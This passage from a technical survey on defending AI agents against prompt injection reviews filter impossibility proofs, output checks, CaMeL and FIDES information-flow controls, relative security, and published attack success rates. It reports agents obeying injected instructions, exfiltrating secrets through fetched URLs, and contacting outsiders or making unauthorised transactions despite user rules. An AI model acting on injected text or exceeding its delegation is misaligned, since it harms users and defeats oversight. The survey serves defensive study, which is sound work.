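Bhatt and colleagues tested the condition on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour. The map arranged prompts by how indirectly they asked for something unsafe and how strongly they appealed to authority. Of its 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. One simulated filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which danger fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did. Other simulated filters were not continuous, because they could jump towards safety. Jumps of one grid step left 55 cells unsafe, jumps of five steps left three, and jumps of eight left none. The test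 shows that a filter's success can depend heavily on whether it is continuous, but it doesn't show that software could rewrite real prompts as effectively, because these filters only moved points on a map.

The trilemma also assumes that the unfiltered model behaves unsafely on some prompt. GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.5 on an earlier map, so the theorem did not apply to it at a threshold of 0.5. Because the trilemma assumes misbehaviour, it cannot show that every useful model must misbehave, and it leaves open whether a model could have precedence without a filter.

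### Real prompts and real filters

Real prompts are finite strings of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "approved" and "refused", so the space of prompts is not connected and step 4 of the proof fails. Bhatt and colleagues reply that the scores of any finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space, where the theorem holds. But the prompt z that gets through may then be one of the added points, which nobody can type. Jiang and Haghtalab's result about networks that can produce any output had the same problem.

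Bhatt and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't assume continuity, for finite sets of prompts. It shows that a filter that preserves utility and is complete must turn at least two different prompts into the same text. The filter turns any unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u), and it would leave D(u) unchanged if D(u) arrived by itself. Both u and D(u) therefore come out as D(u).

This is a minor drawback. Suppose one employee claims an £80 train fare and adds an order to ignore the payment limit, and another sends only the claim. The filter deletes the order, so the assistant receives identical text from both employees, as the company would want. Every safe email still arrives intact. The assistant can no longer tell which employee attempted an attack, but the company can keep a copy of each original email. Bhatt and colleagues agree that a complete filter works by merging different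 inputs in this way, and that this is not a fault.

Many filters don't rewrite prompts. A classifier that either blocks an email or passes it on jumps between two outcomes, so it is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their argument, along with blocklists, safety training, architectural changes, output checks and human review.

Filters that rewrite text can also be discontinuous. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a filter in which a language model reduces untrusted text to plain factual statements and returns "(none)" if nothing legitimate is left. A small change to an email could switch the output from a sentence to "(none)". Shkolnikov combined this filter with labels that tell the model how far to trust each source. In tests on the Gemma 4 26B model, the combination raised the defence's success rate from 27% to 94%, and it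 still succeeded 87% of the time when attackers adapted. Those rates fall well short of a certificate, but the continuous trilemma does not explain the failures.

In the summary of their online collection of proofs, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, Bhatt and colleagues extend the result to any mechanism that prevents the set of unchanged prompts from exactly matching the safe region. This is true almost by definition, because if the unchanged prompts include all the safe ones but don't match the safe region exactly, they must include an unsafe one. Whether a filter can match the safe region exactly is a harder question, and the finite version doesn't rule out that it can.

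### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies usually make filters much smaller than the models they guard, to save time and money. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this gap can make a filter fail. The paper focuses mainly on users who want harmful information, but a filter for strangers' emails faces the same problem.

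Their theorem shows that for any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for that model, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. If such a filter accepts nearly all the harmless prompts, it must accept nearly all the harmful ones too.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have plausible candidates, but the theorem depends on nobody finding a shortcut. If nobody does, recognising a harmful prompt can take more computation than the filter has available.

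In MIT lecture notes on the theorem (2026), the model takes t steps and the filter takes t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is ½ and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes only a million. The theorem describes how this gap grows, so it does not give the size at which a particular commercial filter would start to fail.

The theorem also establishes only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues constructed one for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may seem contrived. They argue that anyone who builds a filter without access to a model's internals must be prepared for every possible model, so a single counterexample is enough. They add that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that specialists had considered theoretical.

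This is a good reply if a regulator has to filter a secretive company's model, but it is less persuasive if a company is guarding its own model, which it can inspect and retrain. The argument also requires varied input, so it doesn't cover some simple systems, such as a refund form that only lets employees pick a trip from a menu and enter an amount in whole pounds.

A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a filter needs about as much computation as the model itself, as well as access to the model's internals. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system. The theorem shows only that every weak filter fails on some model. A filter that has to work on every model must therefore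 be this powerful, but the proof does not show that every model needs such a filter.

Experiments cannot easily settle whether input filters must fail. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave filters progressively more computation, and the rate of harmful outputs fell, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by searching for keywords, so the plateau may partly reflect mislabelled outputs.

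Ball and colleagues also proved that there can be harmful outputs that no efficient output filter can recognise, even one with more computing power than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) shows that the proof constructs a new standard of harm as well as a new model. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Software can easily recognise a payment above £500, so this result does not prevent it from enforcing the refund limit.

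### Judging text by its meaning

The earlier paper *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters that judge text by its meaning. The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models can read and write programs, so no filter can correctly sort every program they handle into permitted and forbidden according to what it does.

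Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and limited inputs. The theorem also rules out only filters that sort every program correctly. A filter that rejected every email containing a program would let no malicious program through, and a refund assistant would lose very little by using it.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument covers outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can put its answer into any reversible code that a user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it. Any innocent-looking output might then be a forbidden text in code. A filter that checks only the output, and has no information about which codes the reader knows, must therefore forbid everything or permit everything. They noted that this strict result does not cover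 a filter that also checks the input.

The argument is more worrying for leaks than for payments, because an attacker might decode a secret from a harmless-looking message, but a payment of £80 still transfers £80 even if it also encodes a hidden message.

Ball and colleagues responded in 2026 that one of Glukhov and colleagues' attacks needs the model and the reader to share a secret that the filter doesn't know. Ball and colleagues' result doesn't need a shared secret, because the reader only has to use more computing time than the filter can. Glukhov and colleagues had also suggested filters that look for suspicious patterns instead of meaning, and Ball and colleagues proved that these fail in the worst case too.

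### Text with nothing forbidden in it

In the trilemma, each prompt has a single danger score, but the sentence "The department head has approved this" can be true in one email and false in another. If the filter's owner scores it as safe, utility preservation requires the filter to let it through even when it is forged, and the forgery passes as an ordinary safe prompt rather than a rare case at the threshold. If the owner scores it as unsafe, a complete filter must also remove or change genuine approvals. Meta's detectors faced a similar problem with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, on which they did little better than chance.

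Ball and colleagues recommend giving filters more computing power, which could help them uncover a disguised instruction or notice that the figures on a receipt don't add up. But neither more computing power nor a perfect understanding of meaning would let a filter tell an honest approval from a forged one with the same wording.

Shkolnikov's filter lets false facts through by design. In one example, a web page states that the Sydney Opera House offers guided tours and then orders the model to ignore its instructions. The filter removes the order and keeps the fact, and the model's answer attributes the information to a web source. If the page were wrong about the tours, the user would still read the error, though the attribution would hint that it might be unreliable. That hint is useful to a person planning a visit, but an assistant that must either pay or refuse a claim still has to decide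 whether to believe the source.

Filters can do more against some kinds of persuasion. None of these theorems prevents a filter from deleting a sentence that praises a submitted paper, and deleting it would help protect judgment integrity. Persuasion that consists of relevant facts is harder to filter. Suppose a supplier's quote describes three successful projects and omits two that failed. Every sentence is true, and a buyer would want to know about the successes, so deleting them would make the quote less useful. A filter that reads only the quote cannot add the two failures.

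## Whether precedence can be certified while influence remains

Untrusted text influences every useful model, but none of the arguments so far shows that some text must make the model do something its trusted instructions don't permit. For some instructions, a short proof shows that no untrusted text can make the model violate them.

### A rule that holds for every email

Suppose the refund assistant's permitted set P(s) contains three kinds of output: paying any whole number of pounds from 1 to 500, asking the department head a question, and paying nothing. A program can tell whether an output belongs to this set by reading the output alone. The developer puts such a program between the model and the payment system. It passes on every output in P(s) and replaces any other with "pay nothing". If Y′ is the output of the combined system, then

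Y′(s, u) = Y(s, u) if Y(s, u) is in P(s), and "pay nothing" otherwise.

Both possibilities are in P(s), so the system has precedence for every email u. The proof assumes that the program works correctly and that the assistant has no other way to move money, but it assumes nothing about the model. It would hold even if the model obeyed every injected order, and the company could switch models without redoing the proof. Emails still determine who gets paid and how much, so they influence the system. This example refutes the claim that influence makes certified precedence impossible.

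Constrained decoding gives the same guarantee while the model is writing. Before choosing each token, the software sets the probability to zero for any token that could not lead to a permitted output. Suppose each digit is a token and the model has written "£5". It may stop or add any digit, because every amount from £50 to £59 is within the limit. After "£50" it may stop or add a zero, and after "£500" it must stop.

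At the start, at least one permitted output is possible. The software never chooses a token that would leave no permitted output possible, and it lets the model stop only when the output is complete and permitted. Permitted outputs have a maximum length, so the model must eventually stop, which proves that its final output is in P(s).

Both methods preserve precedence, but they can treat the same attack differently. Suppose the payment limit is £500 and an email causes the model to attempt a payment of £5,000. The output check rejects the payment, so the attacker receives nothing. Constrained decoding stops the model after "£500", so the attacker receives the largest permitted payment.

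A critic could object that these certificates cover the surrounding software, not the language model. However, a model alone only produces probabilities, so some software always has to choose the tokens. A designer could also build the constraint into the network as a final layer. A useful model with certified precedence already exists if "model" means everything that turns text into an output. The certificate doesn't cover the trained parameters alone, so a narrower definition that includes only those would require a separate proof about them.

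### Proving precedence for the model alone

Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular model with a limited context has precedence, as long as software can check P(s). If emails can be up to 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10^4,699, possible emails. A computer could in principle run the model on each one and check whether any output is forbidden. If the model chooses its tokens at random, the computer could check every possible reply to each email, since the length of replies is limited too.

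Nobody will ever test every possible email one at a time, because there are far more of them than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This rules out only that method. A proof can cover many emails at once. Suppose a tiny network pays a claim only when 3x − 2y − 4 is above zero, where x and y are internal numbers that always lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible value is 3 − 0 − 4 = −1, so the network never pays, whatever email produced x and y.

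This method gets harder to use as networks grow, because it doesn't track how the numbers are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can accumulate until the range is too wide to prove anything. More careful methods track the relationships, but they require more computation.

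Published proofs have covered much smaller networks or narrower claims. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also verified networks with 300 units each, from an experimental system for helping aircraft avoid collisions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) explores a modern language model's possible replies to a prompt and computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a reply will satisfy a given rule. Those limits apply only to that prompt, whereas a certificate of precedence would need a limit that held for every email.

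Faster verification may not be enough, because the model may not have the property being verified. A model that has learned from examples to resist injections may still pay £5,000 in response to some email, perhaps a very strange one. A perfect verifier would then find that email instead of a proof. To certify precedence without constraining the output, a developer would need both a training method that produces the property and a way to prove that it worked.

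### Instructions that depend on facts

The payment limit is easy to enforce because software needs only the amount to check it. Many ordinary instructions require more.

| Trusted instruction | What a checker needs to know | Could a false email get a bad output past the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at most £500 per claim | The amount | No |
| Send email only to colleagues | The recipient's address and an accurate staff list | No |
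| Pay what the department head has approved | Whether the approval took place | Yes, unless the checker reads a trusted record |
| Summarise this email accurately | What the email and the summary mean | Possibly, if another model does the checking |
| Act in my interest | What the user wants and what the action will lead to | Yes |

For an instruction such as "pay what was approved", the permitted set depends on the state of the world w as well as on s, so we can write it as P(s, w). The software doesn't know w. It knows only what trusted sources have confirmed, which leaves several states possible. A developer can still define two sets without relying on the email:

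- The cautious set contains the outputs that are permitted in every possible state.
- The lenient set contains the outputs that are permitted in at least one possible state.

Suppose that trusted sources have confirmed nothing about a £300 claim. The cautious set contains asking the department head and waiting. The lenient set also contains paying the £300, because the approval might be genuine. Neither set contains a payment of £5,000. Software can enforce either set for every email, so the developer can certify either one. Only the lenient set lets the assistant pay an honest claim without asking, but it also lets the assistant pay a forged one, which the cautious set prevents.

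An attacker can therefore succeed by obtaining an output that is in the lenient set but not in the cautious one. This can happen even if the model follows the hierarchy perfectly. For example, the model may rank the developer above the email, correctly read the developer's instruction to pay approved claims, and pay a claim that the email has falsely described as approved. This gap disappears if the software can look up approvals in a secure record, because both sets then permit the payment exactly when the record contains the approval.

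For "act in my interest", the gap between the lenient and cautious sets is very large. The lenient set includes sending a resignation letter, because that would serve the user in some circumstances, and a certificate for this set would permit nearly everything. The cautious set contains very little, because almost any action could harm the user in some circumstances, so a certificate for it would make the agent almost useless.

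### When retrieved text may give instructions

A user might keep a to-do list in a shared document and ask an agent to work through it. The tasks would reach the model in a tool result, which has the lowest rank in Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy. They trained their model to ignore every instruction in tool results, so a model that had learned this perfectly would not do the tasks.

Siu and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that counts any prompt inside a data input as an injection. They argue that such a prompt can be legitimate if it comes from an authorised source and fits the user's task. In their framework, an action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

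- The agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised.
- The particular action serves that objective.
- The instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source.
- Information moves only where permissions allow.

Under one definition, an indirect prompt injection occurs only when the agent follows an unauthorised source's instructions and the resulting action does not fit the user's task. The agent may therefore still follow a stranger's recipe when the user's task calls for it.

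Ordinary software can enforce some of these conditions. Siu and colleagues represent permissions as a network of allowed connections, in which a user may open their own calendar but not somebody else's, and compare it to the access controls that databases and operating systems already use. Checking whether an action serves the user's objective is much harder. The objective comes from a short request in ordinary language, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary information is not explicitly available. They add that one violation corrupts the context for later steps, so the agent needs a new check before each action.

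Suppose a user asks an agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients, and the agent finds one published by a shop that calls for the shop's own most expensive olive oil. Buying the oil arguably serves the user's objective, so even an agent that ranks the user far above any web page might buy it. The shop would then have influenced the purchase for its own benefit without contradicting any trusted instruction. The user could limit the damage by adding "spend at most £20", a rule that software can check.

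### Unclear delegation

People often delegate a task without stating its limits. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 300 scenarios about delegation, the user let an agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender but never said what was excluded. The sender then asked for a different kind of action. The new request carried a similar risk in 82 scenarios and a greater risk in 89. In the other 129, it would have destroyed something, impersonated somebody or leaked data.

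The models carried out about a third of these requests, and fewer after a history of legitimate ones. It is hard to say whether these failures broke precedence, because the user had not explicitly forbidden the new requests. Whether they were in P(s) depends on how broadly one reads the delegation. The history helped the models read it more narrowly, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could also shape the early exchanges to make a later, more harmful request look normal.

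Some of their email threads mixed an authorised job with an unapproved message to an outsider, such as one confirming a commitment to a vendor or telling a recruiter what somebody earned. These threads show how a user can make a vague limit checkable. Nothing labelled the outsider as external, so the agent had to infer this from the email addresses.

GPT-5.2 sometimes contacted the outsider even after the user had said that such messages needed approval. The researchers counted a violation whenever the agent called its email tool with an external address. Software can make the same check before an email is sent, so once the user had stated the rule, a developer could have enforced it even in the threads where GPT-5.2 broke it. This would have taken some of the user's time, because the agent would have had to ask before sending even a harmless reply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also caution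 that an agent that refuses every ambiguous request may be secure but unhelpful.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which agents worked in simulated email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, though each could be done safely. Some agents received a confirmation policy with rules for when to get the user's approval, such as before certain purchases. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

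Astra leaked data at nearly the same rate without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). The models still had to decide when the policy applied, so writing a clear rule did not guarantee that they would follow it. A payment system that blocked every purchase until the user pressed a button would guarantee that the agent never bought anything without confirmation.

### What the current scores measure

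Developers usually report a model's resistance to prompt injection as a success rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect attacks, the latter up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI produced these tests with its GPT-Red attack model and used the same approach to train Astra, so the scores may partly measure how well Astra resists attacks similar to those it saw in training.

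The corresponding figure for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, is less certain. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, citing an analysis of OpenAI's system card by CellCog, an AI research blog. In the card, OpenAI presents these results in a chart and states that both models improved substantially on their predecessors.

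The figure for Luna is hard to reconcile with that statement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on the previous Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time, so it resisted 97.06%. If the tests were the same, the new Luna did worse. OpenAI may have changed the test, or the blog's figures may be a misreading of the chart. Either way, the 97.13% for Sol is a second-hand estimate, and we shouldn't put much weight on its decimal places.

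A different test can also give the same model a very different score. In another OpenAI experiment, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour. When the agent found the board, GPT-6 Sol followed the instructions in 11% of runs, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. Neither 11% nor the roughly 3% implied by Cross's figure is the probability that GPT-6 Sol will fail in a particular workplace, because that depends on which attacks it encounters there.

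Models also score worse when attackers can try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. The estimated rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2.0% mentioned earlier for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also allowed 15 attempts, so it is more comparable to Astra's 8.5% than to Astra's 0.21% failure rate on single attacks.

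For Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed all 200 times. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

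If each of those attempts had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that the chance varied a great deal between cases, with an attack succeeding within a few attempts in some and failing all 200 times in others. An average doesn't show this variation. A model that resists 99.79% of attacks might fail occasionally on all of them or every time on a few, and an attacker who finds one of those few needs only one attempt. A certificate for the payment limit holds for every email, including the worst one.

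### When more training attacks don't help

Developers try to raise these scores by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection does not always make the model more resistant. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

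The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and tested both copies against three new attacks. They reported each copy's failure rate against the attack that worked best on it. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed 47.5% of the time, while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed 27.5%. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method. Training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four comparisons.

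News coverage made the finding sound stronger than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents retrained on more attacks "came out easier to hijack". They were easier to hijack than agents trained on the smaller collection, but the experiment didn't compare them with untrained agents, so it doesn't show that training on attacks made a model more vulnerable than it was before.

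The test was also small. As Zorz points out, it used only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks on them already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The main result is a difference between 19 failures and 11. In the other three comparisons, the two copies differed by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and measured how well those strategies explained attacks the tools had not produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's set levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's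 stopped improving early. A new tool that earned extra rewards for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.6.

They used this tool's attacks in a new training method that also teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task. The resulting Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, and standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. But when attackers could rewrite each attack about 250 times, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model.

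A developer could not prevent those remaining failures simply by turning the benchmark's scoring program into an output check like the one for emails to outsiders. The scoring program is given the instruction the researchers planted, such as sending $10 to a particular account. A deployed agent doesn't have that information, and its user might have a good reason to send $10 to the same account.

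## Guarantees from controls outside the model

Software can check that a refund is no more than £500, but the amount alone doesn't show whether the user or a stranger prompted the refund. Some designers therefore track where an agent's commands and data come from. They assume that any model that reads untrusted text may obey it, and they limit what can happen if it does.

### Writing the plan before reading the text

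In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, implements this idea. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

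Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to tell Bob about a meeting but doesn't have his email address. The plan has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in those messages.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If a message in the channel orders the agent to delete Bob's account, the quarantined model may obey, but it can only return text where the address should be. No step of the plan deletes an account, so the account is safe however persuasive the message is. The proof depends on how the interpreter works, not on whether either model can spot an attack.

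*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Trusted information alone determines the plan, and the agent makes only the calls that the plan contains. If P(s) is the set of call sequences that the plan allows, control-flow integrity is a kind of precedence. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes and what data goes into each call.

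That data can do harm too. If the message in the channel gives a false address for Bob, the third step sends Bob's direct message to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small program that allows or blocks the call based on its contents and their labels. A policy could block direct messages to any address taken from untrusted text. This would stop the attack, but also legitimate messages to Bob, because his real address comes from the same channel.

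CaMeL's policies check one call at a time while the plan is running. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before it starts. For example, it can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval. It treats every loop as if it might repeat any number of times, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that relies more heavily on labels and does not need a complete plan in advance. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent computes from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. The summary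 is untrusted if either document is.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading what is inside. FIDES then applies two main rules:

- An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if it rests on trusted data.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

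Developers can loosen the rule about trusted data, for instance by letting untrusted text into the body of a message but not into the list of recipients.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It covers secrets that the agent copies or computes with, but not what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent uses. They judged that noninterference would in effect bar the agent, once it had read anything secret, from making any call that outsiders can see.

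### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these systems, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, along with attacks planted in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack succeeded among those CaMeL is designed to stop. With CaMeL, the agent used nearly three times as many tokens.

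A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the loss can be much larger. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two language models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded.

Costa and colleagues' results help to explain why the loss of usefulness varies. They classified each AgentDojo task by whether its sequence of tool calls depended on what the agent read during the task. The table shows the share of tasks where it did, and how many tasks GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

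| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Completed by an ordinary agent without rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Completed by an ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Completed by FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost the most usefulness in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on what the agent reads. For example, a banking task may tell the agent to read a bill and pay it, but the rules block a payment based on an untrusted file. In travel, the loss occurred because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's later o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models can recover some of the lost usefulness, but they cannot complete tasks that the rules forbid.

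The system's security also came from the rules. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either agent when the rules were applied.

One of the banking tasks shows how little a plan written in advance can guarantee. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In the reruns of CaMeL without policies, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program with one command for each tool, so that the program could carry out any instruction the file might contain. The agent followed its plan, but whoever wrote the file could use every tool.

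*The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent, Randori, which completed about twice as many banking tasks with its rules on as CaMeL did with policies. Randori's plans can include an explicit step that marks untrusted data as trusted. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked it to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to mark data as trusted, this attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind.

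### An agent that never obeys strangers

Proving that an agent doesn't leak private data requires a definition of a leak. Noninterference is too strict, since it would forbid a calendar assistant from telling anyone when its user is free. Another option is to list what the agent may disclose, but each task would need a new list. Dongol uses the task as the standard for what counts as a leak.

Dongol considers agents in which a trusted planner writes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call. The definition compares the real agent, whose model may follow instructions in the untrusted text it has read, with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never follows such instructions.

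A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same texts and the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. The attacker can then tell the two secrets apart. For an agent A, let L(A) be the set of all pairs of secrets that some choice of texts lets an attacker tell apart. These secrets include whatever the agent had in memory at the start. The real agent has relative security if

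L(real agent) ⊆ L(reference agent).

Prompt injection doesn't let the attacker tell apart any secrets that they couldn't tell apart by sending other texts to an agent that ignores injected instructions.

Dongol's simplest example is an agent that looks up a user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary of it. The agent can also fetch web pages, although this task doesn't require it. An attacker's email tells the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's website, using a web address that contains the account number. If the model obeys, the attacker's server receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so no email would make it reveal the number. The real agent therefore lacks relative security.

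In the fenced version of the summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the attempt and the attacker learns nothing. This agent has relative security, and Alice still gets her summary.

In the meeting reply example, Alice allows her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The attacker's email orders the agent to send the calendar without asking for a meeting. The model obeys, which breaks Alice's rule. But the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting, so the real agent still has relative security against this attack.

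The result changes if the same agent also holds a private reset code from another task and the attacker's email tells it to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so an agent that obeys lacks relative security.

An agent can also satisfy relative security while revealing far more than its task requires. Suppose the task lets anyone submit one guess at a secret six-digit code and find out whether it is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The agent still satisfies the definition, because an attacker could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which this agent fails. In this version, the text sent to the reference agent may depend on the attacker's original text but not on the secrets.

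### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that an agent with a fence has relative security, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The fence covers every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- Nothing gives those tools back later in the run.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on the secrets or on what the monitor allows.
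- The run comes to an end.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach them, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

Within these limits, the theorem holds even if the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it follows them, and even if an injected call can include any secret in the agent's memory.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the model has no injected instructions to obey. After that, the monitor silently refuses every injected call. A refused call changes nothing that the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait during it. Both agents take every other step together, with the same monitor results. The two runs therefore have the same secrets, attacker texts and visible messages, so any leak in the real agent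 is also a leak in the reference agent.

To protect private data, an agent must lose its sending tool before it has both untrusted text and private data in memory. Suppose an agent reads an email, then looks up a secret, and only then loses the tool. The model could follow instructions in the email and send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the email and the secret is still too late if the agent had other private data in memory from the start. An agent that handles many emails in a row has a similar problem, because when it gets the tool back for the next task, the model could use it to follow instructions in the previous email. Dongol's solution is to clear everything the model has read before restoring the tool.

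The theorem also assumes that the monitor controls every route to the outside world. If Alice's email program displays the summary and automatically loads an image from the attacker's server, the request for the image could carry her account number past the monitor.

A fence suits the summariser because it can do its task without the tool it loses. A fence would make the refund assistant useless, because the assistant has to read a claim before paying it. Relative security wouldn't reveal this problem, since the reference agent loses the same tool.

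### What relative security excludes

Dongol's work covers leaks and explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything. Suppose an email makes the refund assistant pay £5,000 to a stranger. If the payment would be the same whatever private data the assistant held, it reveals no secret, so the assistant could have relative security and still lose the money.

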